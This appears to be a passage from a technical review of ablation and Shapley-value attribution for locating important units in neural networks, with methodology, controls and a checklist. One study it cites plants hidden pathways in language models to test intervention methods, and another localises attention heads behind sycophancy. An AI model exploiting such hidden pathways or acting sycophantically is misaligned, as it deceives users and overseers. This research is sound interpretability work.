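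Of the single-neuron lesions, those to inputs −1 and −9 did the most damage. Lesioning neuron 0 had almost no effect, although it had the highest Shapley score. This was more puzzling because, when connections were lesioned one at a time, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself. Cutting that connection alone crippled the network, even though cutting it together with neuron 0's ten other connections did almost no harm.

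Fakhar and Hilgetag found the reason by recording the neurons' activity. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 raises its activity, and an inhibitory loop from the neuron to itself lowers it. As long as the loop works, other outputs exceed it and the player keeps moving and shooting. Without the loop, input −4 drives neuron 0 so high that the player mostly does nothing and soon gets shot. If the connection from input −4 is missing too, nothing drives neuron 0 and the network plays normally again. Lesioning the whole neuron cuts both connections, so it does no harm. This is a version of the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion repairs the damage from the first.

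A simplified game reproduces the pattern. Its only players are the loop and the connection from input −4, and performance is 1 when the network plays normally and 0 when it freezes. The network freezes only when the connection is intact and the loop is cut. Adding the loop therefore changes nothing if the connection is cut and raises performance by 1 if the connection is intact, so the loop's score is the average, one half. Adding the connection lowers performance by 1 if the loop is cut and changes nothing if the loop is intact, so the connection scores minus one half. Cutting the loop from the intact network lowers performance from 1 to 0, while cutting only the connection leaves it at 1.

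The measured scores had the same signs, strongly positive for the loop and strongly negative for the connection from input −4. That connection looked irrelevant when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut it alone, although it causes the problem that the loop solves. They detected its effect by combining lesions. When they measured the interactions between all pairs of connections, the loop and this connection had the strongest positive interaction.

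However, the mechanism doesn't explain neuron 0's own Shapley score. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute that score to the loop, but the calculation for whole neurons keeps the loop intact whenever neuron 0 is present. No coalition therefore includes the harmful state, in which neuron 0 is present without its loop. Neuron 0 must be useful in some other way when certain other neurons are missing, but Fakhar and Hilgetag don't identify how.

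### Biased lesions or two different questions

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results and that the Shapley scores were more accurate. Single lesions did not reveal the roles of neuron 0 and input −4. They also consider the single-lesion results incoherent, because the most important connection belonged to a neuron that seemed not to matter. In the Shapley ranking, the most important connections belonged to the most important neurons. They recommend using single lesions to test a specific hypothesis, not to map which part does what.

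They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also lowered the game score more, but the change in correlations was unrelated to the Shapley scores. Fakhar and Hilgetag think the agreement between the two single-lesion measures is misleading because it adds confidence in a ranking they consider wrong.

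One can also read both results as correct. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network has little effect and cutting its loop has a large one, but these are different interventions, so the results don't contradict each other. To call one of the measures biased, one would need to know the neurons' true contributions independently of both. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe their network as a ground-truth model, but by this they mean that they have complete access to its parts. They have no separate record of how much each part contributes, and they judge the single lesions against the Shapley scores. The agreement between two measurements taken after the same lesions is also unsurprising.

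*ModelLens* (2026) applies this second view to a system that predicts which AI model will suit a task. It removes each input feature from the full system and computes Shapley-style scores. A model's name and its description each help considerably on their own, but each adds less when the system already has the other. The paper presents the two analyses as complementary because removal measures a feature's importance when all the others are present, while the Shapley-style scores show the overlap between features.

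The second view is right when the aim is to predict what happens when someone removes a neuron from a working network, because the single ablation effect is exactly what is being predicted. No average over damaged networks can measure that effect more accurately. Fakhar and Hilgetag have the better case when the aim is to find every part that can take part in a function, because single lesions miss a part if something else cancels or replaces its influence.

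Their evidence comes from one small network that plays poorly. They chose it from 32 evolutionary runs because it had reached 1,300 points in training, nearly four times its later average. They point out that its wiring is wasteful, since evolution could have removed the harmful connection instead of adding a loop to suppress it. The study shows that a trained network can contain a neuron that has a top score but almost no effect when removed alone. One network can't show how common such neurons are.

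### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers have long discussed cases like the network in which either neuron is enough. By a simple test of causation, something causes an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. The test fails when an effect is overdetermined, which means it has several causes that are each sufficient on their own. If two rocks hit a bottle at once, each hard enough to break it, then by this test neither broke it, because the bottle would have broken with only one of them. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablating units one at a time applies the same test to neural networks and systematically misses redundant causes.

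Ablation can understate a neuron's effect even when the causes are only partly redundant. Mueller describes two neurons that drive a third, whose response levels off once either of them is active. Suppose the third neuron's output is 0.05 with neither input active, 0.95 with one and just under 1 with both. When both are active, ablating one lowers the output by less than 0.05, although that input could raise it by 0.90 on its own and has a Shapley score of about 0.48. Ablation would still detect this small effect, but Mueller notes that researchers usually keep only the units whose effects exceed some threshold, so they may treat the neuron as having no effect.

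*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three formal definitions of a cause, using the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause under all three definitions. If either was enough, each is still a cause under the two older definitions, because they allow us to test one event while supposing that the other didn't happen. Halpern's modified definition allows other facts to be held fixed only as they actually were, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

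Halpern sees advantages in both answers and says he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right. This supports treating the Shapley score and the single ablation effect as answers to different questions. But all three definitions agree that anything that passes the simple but-for test is a cause. Each neuron in the both-or-neither network passes it, so a neuron can have a Shapley score of zero and still be a cause under all three definitions.

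The measure Chockler and Halpern propose in *Responsibility and Blame* avoids both failures in the table. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1 for the result. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

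A neuron has responsibility 1 if the network needs both neurons, 1/2 if either is enough, and 1 in the both-or-neither network. In a network of eleven interchangeable neurons that works as long as at least six are intact, each neuron has a single-ablation effect of 0, a Shapley score of 1/11 and a responsibility of 1/6. However, finding $k$ requires searching through sets of neurons, and responsibility doesn't measure how much performance would be lost.

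It is unclear how often strict overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Mueller also wrote that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions often add up, so ablation can detect each of them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in a language model, reported three attention heads that can substitute for one another. Two of them gave the strongest signals in their layer when ablated individually, so the redundancy is at most partial.

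### When the score and the ablation agree

The two measures treat joint contributions differently. As in the uniqueness proof above, one can write performance as a sum of terms, each of which counts only if every unit in some set $R$ is intact. Let $c_R$ be the size of the term for $R$. Removing unit $i$ from the intact network deletes every term whose set includes $i$, while the Shapley score divides each term equally among its members:

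$$\text{single ablation effect}_i = \sum_{R \ni i} c_R, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{c_R}{|R|}.$$

When either of two neurons is enough to produce the behaviour, each has its own term of 1 and they share a term of −1. Removing one of them has an effect of $1 - 1 = 0$, but its score is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$.

The two measures are equal if every unit contributes independently, so that there are no joint terms, or if the joint terms cancel out. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of independent contributions in a study of connections between components of GPT-2 small. It uses noising and denoising to sort the connections into three kinds: AND, where the receiving component needs all of its inputs; OR, where one input is enough; and ADDER, where the inputs add up. Removing two connections into the same component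 changed the output much more than removing one for ADDER connections, but only about as much for AND connections.

Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this was likely because Chen and colleagues had classed connections as OR if denoising picked them out and noising did not. They also found that the ADDER connections contributed the most to the output. But the proportions of the three kinds depended on the search method, so the study doesn't show how much of the model is additive.

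Shapley scores and single ablation effects can rank units in the same order even when their values differ. If all terms involve sets of the same size $r$, the ablation effect is $r$ times the Shapley score, so the rankings match. In the chain of three neurons described earlier, for example, each neuron scores one third of the total, and removing any one of them eliminates the whole total. If a network has only single and pairwise terms, the ablation effect is twice the Shapley score, minus what the unit would contribute alone. The rankings then agree among units that contribute equally on their own.

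Other conditions guarantee agreement in only one direction. If a unit's contribution never shrinks as more of the other units are left intact, the effect of ablating it alone is at least as large as its score, so a high score guarantees a large effect. If its contribution never grows as more are left intact, as with backups and saturation, the effect is at most as large as the score. A low score then guarantees that the effect is not large, but the effect can be small even when the score is high.

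Large networks don't generally satisfy either condition. A filter in Inception-v3 contributes almost nothing when most of the network is missing, more when enough other filters are present for it to work with, and possibly little again when its backups are also present. But Inception-v3's scores mostly reflect nearly complete networks, so a top score there is better evidence that removing that filter alone has a large effect than a top Shapley score is in general. In Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, Dixit and colleagues found that removing one expert with a very high score cut average accuracy by about 16 points, from 87.8 per cent.

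Testing whether the scores agree with the effects of removing single filters takes much less computation than estimating the scores. For the 100 highest-scoring filters, it requires 101 evaluations, one of the intact network and one with each filter removed. The sampling that produced the Shapley scores can't replace this test, because it removes filters one after another, and only the first removal in each sampled order shows the effect of removing a filter alone. The 3,000 orders sampled for Inception-v3 therefore measured this effect for at most 3,000 of the 17,216 filters, usually on a single batch of 128 images.

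## Running an ablation test that can fail

Removing enough units damages almost any network, so a drop in performance supports a claim about particular units only if the experiment could also have contradicted that claim. That depends on what replaces the removed units' output, whether the attribution score estimates the effect of that replacement, how the experimenter measures behaviour, and which other units they remove for comparison.

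### What to put in the unit's place

Later layers need a value from every unit, so an ablation has to replace the unit's value with another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the current input, and only this harm reflects what the unit contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

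Zero is the easiest replacement value, but it isn't necessarily neutral. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a unit's output as its average plus its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. For example, a neuron whose output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 carries almost no information about the input, but training has adapted the later layers to a steady signal of about 5. Setting the neuron to zero may do great damage, while setting it to its average does almost none. When zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation, the network relies more on the unit's average output than on its variation.

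*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on the top 1 per cent of units for various grammatical rules. In Llama, Mistral and most of the other models, the performance drops from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988, because the average activations in these models are close to zero. In GPT-2, where average activations are often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541.

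Mean ablation requires a decision about which average to use. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, notes that a neuron's usual level differs between positions in the text, such as a keyword and a variable name in computer code. An average over all positions may be wrong for each of them. The average can also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 5 for a neuron that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half.

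Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with its value on another input, chosen at random. The unit does produce this value, but the value may carry false information about the current input. Counterfactual ablation uses an input that differs only in the relevant respect, such as the names in a sentence. This limits the false information, but someone has to construct a suitable matching input for every prompt.

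Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal output and $M(x; a)$ its output with the unit fixed at $a$, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement has the average loss of the constants it draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Any damage beyond this minimum is therefore spoofing. On the task of naming the person who receives something, Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and feed-forward block of GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent of the damage of zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that of mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that of resampling.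 The drawback is that one has to find the constant by gradient descent for every unit and task.

The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on grade-school mathematics by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with averages. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one kind of task in Qwen2.5-32B hurt performance on that kind more than on others under zero, mean and counterfactual replacement.

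The choice of replacement values matters much more in sufficiency tests, where an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces all the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of predictions survived such a test with zeros but only 3 per cent with resampled values. When the experimenters replaced only those few components instead, the results for the different replacement values were within seven points of each other.

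### States the network never met in training

A value that a neuron often takes can still be abnormal in combination with other neurons' values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two neurons whose joint activations always lie within a distance $r$ of some centre. Measured from that centre, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural states. Copying the first neuron's value from the first state into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the natural range. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

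Measuring how unusual the altered activations are doesn't reliably detect the pernicious kind. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond when an experimenter altered an activation. Liu and Chen then tried to identify which of the interventions that produced the expected answer had worked only through a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than guessing.

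Liu and Chen's evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on later neurons leaving their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, on a grammar task and with a search method barred from using the genuine signal, about 30 per cent did. All these interventions insert activations instead of removing units, so the figures may not apply to ablation.

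An older answer is to retrain the network after the removal. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to evaluate scores for pixels, not neurons. ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The paper's image classifier was 76.68 per cent accurate on unaltered images. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from showing the original network a kind of image it had never seen, not from a lack of information in the remaining pixels.

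The same paper gives a small example of how this can mislead. It uses data with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that puts those four last. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly damages the model, so the worst possible ranking looks good. With retraining, performance doesn't drop until three quarters of the features are gone and the informative ones start being removed.

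*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests, although each measurement requires a full training run. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every score and every fraction of pixels removed. They acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores, and that performance may not fall until the last of several redundant features is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) emphasises that accuracy after retraining also depends on how much the altered images still reveal about the class. For example, if the removed pixels trace the outline of a bird, the shape of the gap shows that the picture contains a bird.

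For neurons, retraining has a more basic problem, because the remaining neurons can learn to do what the removed ones did. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes a model that finds names of people and places in text. Removing random neurons lowered its score to 0.219 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rounds of retraining raised the score to 0.330, and more training brought it slightly above its original level. Retraining thus shows whether a network could learn to work without some neurons. The claim that neurons are critical is about the network as it is, so it is better to test that claim by leaving the weights alone and comparing several replacement values.

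### Matching the score to the intervention

Activation times gradient estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. If the experimenter replaces the activation $\bar{u}$ with some other value $r$, the same first-order expansion gives

$$P(\bar{u}) - P(r) \approx (\bar{u} - r)\,P'(\bar{u}).$$

A neuron with an activation of 5, an average activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.5 for zero ablation and 0 for mean ablation. A ranking made for zero ablation can therefore fail a test that uses mean ablation, even when neither contains an error.

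In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much this matters in a network small enough to test exhaustively. The network, flyvis, models the fruit fly's visual system. It has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, wired according to anatomical maps of the fly's brain, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in films. All connections from one cell type to another share a strength factor, which gives 604 classes of connection. Dhawan used these classes as the units, removing each in turn from ten trained versions of the network. He recorded the change in the network's motion responses to drifting stripes and to stripes that swap light and dark at each step, which makes the network report motion in the opposite direction.

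Dhawan compared these measured effects with two gradient-based scores, integrated gradients and edge attribution patching, which applies activation times gradient to connections. Removing a connection meant replacing its signal with either zero or a held-out average, which is the connection's average signal during films of motion in other directions.

| Score | Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement in the experiment | Rank correlation, drifting stripes | Rank correlation, swapping stripes | Share of the true top 20 in the score's top 20 |
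|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 50.0% |
| Edge attribution patching | zero | held-out average | 0.190 | 0.062 | 48.5% |
| Edge attribution patching | held-out average | held-out average | 0.884 | 0.860 | 65.5% |
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 47.3% |
| Integrated gradients | zero | held-out average | 0.122 | 0.007 | 44.0% |
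| Integrated gradients | held-out average | held-out average | 0.565 | 0.385 | 50.5% |

The mismatch almost eliminated the agreement over all 604 classes. The arbitrary ranking of negligible connections was only part of the reason, because among the 100 classes with the largest measured effects, matching edge attribution patching to the experiment raised the rank correlation from 0.132 to 0.783. The mismatch interfered much less with finding the most important connections. Mismatched scores may therefore still give a useful list of candidates, but they don't predict the sizes of the effects.

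Even the matched scores missed important connections. Listing the 20 connections with the largest effects for each of two responses in ten networks gives 400 entries. Integrated gradients ranked 127 of these outside its own top 40, and edge attribution patching ranked 72 outside its own. Inhibitory connections, which reduce the activity of the receiving cell, made up 44.1 per cent of those missed by integrated gradients and 50.0 per cent of those missed by edge attribution patching. They also made up 43 to 46 per cent of all the connections on the lists, so the results don't support Dhawan's prediction that the scores would miss inhibitory connections disproportionately often.

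A careless test would have seemed to confirm the prediction. Dhawan compared zero-based scores with removals that used each connection's average during the same film, and found 166 and 149 misses, of which 56.0 and 63.1 per cent were inhibitory. This apparent bias disappeared when the scores matched the intervention and the averages came from other films.

Averages from the same film are also flawed because they differ between films and so carry information about the network's input. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's responses when these averages replaced everything else. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But in 13 of those 16, the set contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the replacement values must have supplied the information about the film.

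Measuring the effect of each class individually also didn't identify a small set that was sufficient on its own. With all other connections set to zero, Dhawan had to keep a median of 320 of the 604 classes, starting with those that had the largest measured effects, before the network reproduced most of its responses. The study covers only one architecture, and six of the ten networks responded very weakly to swapping stripes, which makes some of the relative effects unreliable. Its design is still worth copying on a smaller scale in large models. Ablating only top-scoring units can reveal false alarms but not misses, so the test should also include a random sample of low-scoring units.

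### Checking the code and the metric

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined what can go wrong when ablating single heads in GPT-2 small. In each layer, the attention block places the outputs of twelve heads side by side, and a matrix then mixes them before they enter the residual stream. Removing a head requires zeroing its slice before the mixing. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a slice of the same size after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's contribution without removing any head's contribution completely.

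The effects measured by the faulty and corrected programs had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The faulty program still produced a ranking, so the error was not apparent from its results alone. Huang's corrected code checks directly that the ablation zeroes the requested slice and leaves all the others unchanged, and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

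The metric needs room to move in the direction the claim predicts. Huang used a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent right. The contrasting task was addition of numbers up to 20, on which the model scored 0.0 per cent. A study could report that ablating the copying heads didn't lower accuracy on addition, but the same would be true of any heads, because accuracy was already zero.

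When a model answers nearly every question correctly, accuracy can show large losses but may miss smaller ones. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 on the copying task, or a typical probability of about 0.44. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which would reduce a probability of 0.44 to about 0.29. The correct word may well still be the model's first choice at that probability, in which case accuracy would not change.

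Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a clear case of this in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on the task of naming a recipient. Ablating five heads changed accuracy by less than one point, but the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities). Saturation can also distort an attribution score computed from a probability already close to 1.

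Continuous measures detect smaller effects, but they also pick up numerical noise. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) repeated some interventions in low-precision arithmetic with a different batch size. The largest shift in the results was 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. The experimenters therefore ignored any interaction smaller than three times this noise, and wrote down their decision rules before each step.

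### Random and layer-matched controls

When all 144 heads of GPT-2 small are ranked by a noisy measurement, some will reach the top partly by luck. Huang therefore chose the top five on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on another 100. The heads ranked almost identically on the two halves, with a correlation of 0.974. This agreement shows that the sample was large enough, but because both halves come from the same template, it doesn't show that these heads matter for copying in ordinary text.

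A control estimates how much damage to expect from ablating heads chosen without the score. Huang made 1,000 random selections of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the five top-scoring heads. In both cases, Huang measured the average effect of ablating the heads one at a time.

| Heads | Mean loss of log-probability | Middle 90% of selections |
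|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched random | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 random selections did as much damage as the top five units. If $k$ of $B$ random selections do at least as much damage as the chosen units, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, which here gives about 0.001 for each control. Ten random selections would be too few, because the p-value couldn't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

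It remained uncertain whether the heads were specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but the p-value against random heads was 0.078. In a larger repeat with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The same test did indicate specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model. In either case, a task on which the model never succeeds is a poor basis for the comparison, since there is no ability to preserve.

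Layer matching matters because some layers are far more sensitive to ablation than others. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes removing six random layers from a small Qwen model. A selection that included the first layer gave a perplexity of 204,370, while those without it averaged 350. Four of Huang's top five heads were in the first two layers, so comparing them with heads from the whole model could have made them seem important just because of where they were.

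A score may also reflect properties other than position. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also compares its selected neurons with random ones from the same type of weight matrix and with neurons that have unusually large weights. The random baseline needs repeating too. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), an audit of neuron-selection methods, ran it with three seeds.

### An invented example

Comparing the highest-scoring neurons only with random neurons from anywhere in the model can overstate the evidence that the score has found critical neurons. In an invented example, a language model answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly. Zeroing the ten neurons with the highest scores lowers accuracy to 62 per cent, while zeroing ten random neurons from anywhere in the model lowers it only to 79 per cent. But zeroing ten random neurons from the same layers as the top ten lowers it to 64 per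 cent, nearly as far as zeroing the top ten themselves.

The experiment still shows that zeroing the top ten neurons damages performance. But it gives little reason to think that these ten matter more than other neurons in the same layers, because zeroing the layer-matched set lowers accuracy by 16 points, compared with 18 for the top ten. The two-point difference is ten questions. Chance could easily produce it if the two damaged networks differ on 60 questions, with the control right on 35 and the other right on 25.

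More questions would reduce this uncertainty, but the experimenter also needs more random sets. If 30 out of 100 layer-matched sets lower accuracy to 62 per cent or less, the p-value is 31/101, or 0.31, and the test has not shown that the ranking within layers is better than chance. If none does, the p-value is about 0.01. The score then carries some information about individual neurons, but ablating the top-scoring neurons may still lower accuracy by only two points more than ablating a typical random set.

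The result also doesn't show that the top ten neurons are useless. Their layers may contain many neurons that are each important, or zeroing any ten neurons there may push later layers into an abnormal state. Repeating both ablations with average activations instead of zeros would help distinguish these explanations. If ablating the top ten then lowered performance by 12 points and ablating the random sets lowered it by one, spoofing had probably hidden a real difference.

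Xu got a result this close when testing Pythia 1B on continuing ordered sequences, such as the days of the week. Ablating five selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, while ablating a layer-matched random set lowered it by 21 points on average across ten sets, with a standard deviation of 29.5. Xu warns that layer-matched controls vary widely when the selected heads lie in the earliest layers, where almost any removal can be disastrous. A control that varies this much can't establish whether the selected heads are special.

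### Checklist

- State the unit, the number removed and the behaviour that should change, and decide beforehand what result would count against the claim.
- Check in the code that the ablation alters only the intended units.
- Use at least two replacement values, and take averages from inputs outside the test set.
- Compute the score for the same replacement that the experiment uses.
- Choose a task on which the intact model is well above the floor and below the ceiling, and report a continuous measure alongside accuracy.
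- Select units on one set of data and test them on another.
- Compare them with many random sets, both from the whole network and from the same layers, and report the spread as well as the average.
- Ablate some low-scoring units to look for misses.
- Before calling units specific to a task, test them on another task that the model can do.

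## What happens when the top-scoring neurons are removed together

Removing the top-scoring units together usually does far more damage than removing the same number of random units, in both image networks and language models. The scores are therefore informative about which sets of units matter. The evidence that a few particular units are critical is weaker, because some experiments removed 20 units and others several hundred thousand, and few compared the chosen units with others from the same layers.

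### Inception-v3 without its top filters

In the best-known result, Ghorbani and Zou ablated the filters of Inception-v3 in order of their Shapley scores, starting with the highest, by fixing each filter at its average output. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, fell from 74 per cent to 38 per cent after 10 removals and to 8 per cent after 20. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. After 30 removals in Shapley order, accuracy was no better than chance. When they ranked the filters by conductance instead, it took about twice as many removals to reduce accuracy to chance.

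Twenty filters are about 0.1 per cent of the network, and breaking it by removing filters at random took about 1,500 removals. The high-scoring filters are clearly a set that matters far more than its size suggests.

However, random filters from the whole network are a weak comparison. The 100 highest-scoring filters tend to lie in the early layers of Inception-v3, which are narrow. The first layer has only 32 filters, and everything later depends on them. Twenty random picks from 17,216 filters will miss that layer about 96 per cent of the time. Some of the difference between 8 per cent and 74 per cent may therefore come from the layers rather than the particular filters, and only a control that removes random filters from the same layers could separate the two effects.

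### Filters for a single category

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter to one category, testing zebra, dumbbell, police van and carousel separately. They measured performance by recall, the share of photographs in the category that the network labels correctly. To find filters specific to each category, they first excluded the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. In each case, removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recall and left overall accuracy intact.

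For carousels, recall was 20 per cent after removing ten filters chosen by Shapley value and 8 per cent after removing twenty. With filters chosen by conductance, it was 64 and 40 per cent. Both methods used 25 images. If the test also used 25, which fits all four figures, the network recognised five and then two carousels after the Shapley removals, and sixteen and then ten after the conductance removals. The gap is too wide to be due to chance in the choice of photographs, but the result covers only one category.

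Removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value also did more damage than removing those ranked highest by weight size, response size or single ablation effect. The comparison with single ablation does not prove that single effects miss redundant filters, because with 25 images, recall can only change in steps of four percentage points. Removing one filter from the intact network will often change none of the 25 answers, so many filters would tie at zero and their order would be arbitrary. A continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct category, would have tested single ablation more fairly.

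The unchanged overall accuracy is weaker evidence that these filters are specific than it appears. Excluding the generally important filters beforehand makes a large drop unlikely. And with a thousand categories, failing on every image in one category lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the removals could make the network fail on ten related categories while lowering it by only one point. One of the critical zebra filters responds to diagonal stripes, which tigers also have, so recall on tigers would be a much more sensitive test than overall accuracy.

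The exclusion also changes what "critical for zebras" means. The network may well rely most on general filters for edges and textures when it recognises a zebra, but the procedure removed those from the list. The remaining filters matter for recognising zebras, but matter less than the removed ones for recognising everything else.

### Repairing a network by removing filters

A filter can have a negative score, which suggests the network would do better without it. Ghorbani and Zou used negative scores to repair the SqueezeNet classifier they had trained to tell men from women. They tested it on PPB, a set of photographs that, by their account, represents black women, white women, black men and white men equally. It classified only 54.7 per cent of the black women correctly. They scored every filter by its contribution to accuracy on PPB and ablated those with the most negative scores. Accuracy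 on black women rose to 81.9 per cent and average accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent, while accuracy on the original collection of faces fell only slightly. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised the average to only 88.7 per cent.

These figures imply that accuracy fell for at least one group. Accuracy on black women rose by 27.2 points. If they make up a quarter of the photographs, their gain alone raises the average by 6.8 points, which is the entire increase. The changes for the other three groups must then cancel out. Ghorbani and Zou report a substantial improvement for white women, so accuracy on men must have fallen.

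The ablation may therefore have worked mainly by making the network more likely to output "woman". An engineer could get a similar effect by lowering the threshold for that output, without removing any filters. Comparing the two methods would show whether the ablated filters had anything to do with black women's faces in particular. The improvement is useful either way to someone who only wants a fairer classifier, but that comparison is needed to support the claim that these filters were responsible for the bias.

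Ghorbani and Zou's other repair concerned adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image imperceptibly so that the network mislabels it. They measured performance as the attacker's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images, so a high-scoring filter contributed more to the attacker's success than to the network's accuracy. After they ablated the top 16 filters, the attacker's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. When they ranked filters by conductance instead, they had to ablate 20 to get the same protection, and accuracy fell to 53.2 per cent.

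The paper acknowledges that the altered network was still vulnerable to an attacker who designed new images for it. The 16 filters were necessary for the original attack, but a new attack could use other filters. However, attacks designed on other architectures became 37 per cent less successful on average. The filters' scores for the attack had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their scores for ordinary accuracy, so which filters count as critical depends heavily on the performance measure.

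### Testing an ablation score by ablation

Ghorbani and Zou's score is an average of the effects of ablation on accuracy, and they tested it by ablating filters and measuring accuracy. Because the score and the test use the same intervention and the same measure, one might suspect the test was bound to succeed.

The collapse after removing the 30 top-scoring filters was a new result that the scores did not guarantee. Each score averages over random sets of missing filters, and the sampled orders almost certainly never removed those 30 before any others. By the time a random order has removed 1,500 filters, it has removed on average fewer than three of the top 30. The test could have failed if removing one high-scoring filter had undone the damage from removing another, as happened with the lesions in the Space Invaders network.

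Some filters may score high by luck on the photographs in the sample. Ghorbani and Zou split the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet in half and kept one half for testing. Removing filters that had scored high only by luck would not have lowered overall accuracy so much on new photographs, so luck does not explain that drop. The main text describes no such split for the PPB faces, so part of the repair may be specific to those photographs, and the improvement on new faces could be smaller.

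New images cannot reveal an error that the score and the test share. Suppose that fixing a filter at its average output gives the later layers misleading input, so that most of the damage is spoofing. The filter will score high, and removing it will do damage on every photograph, including the held-out ones. Only a different replacement value could expose the error. Held-out images from ImageNet also show little about drawings or medical scans, and nothing about what the filters compute.

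The comparison with conductance is uneven for a related reason. Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley scores for accuracy under average replacement, which is what their test measures, whereas conductance measures something else. The Shapley ranking's success shows that it is the better guide to which filters to remove, at least in these networks, but not that conductance gives a worse account of how signals flow through them.

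### Seven rankings of rows in five language models

Ablation is a more independent test of scores that come from gradients or activations. *Faithfulness to Refusal*, an audit from July 2026, ran this test on language models. Its units are rows of the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks. Each row produces one number in the block's intermediate or final output. LLaMA-3.1-8B, the main example, has 1,376,256 of these rows. The experimenters used seven methods to rank the rows of five models with one to twelve billion parameters, zeroed a share of the rows without retraining, and measured perplexity on text not used for the ranking.

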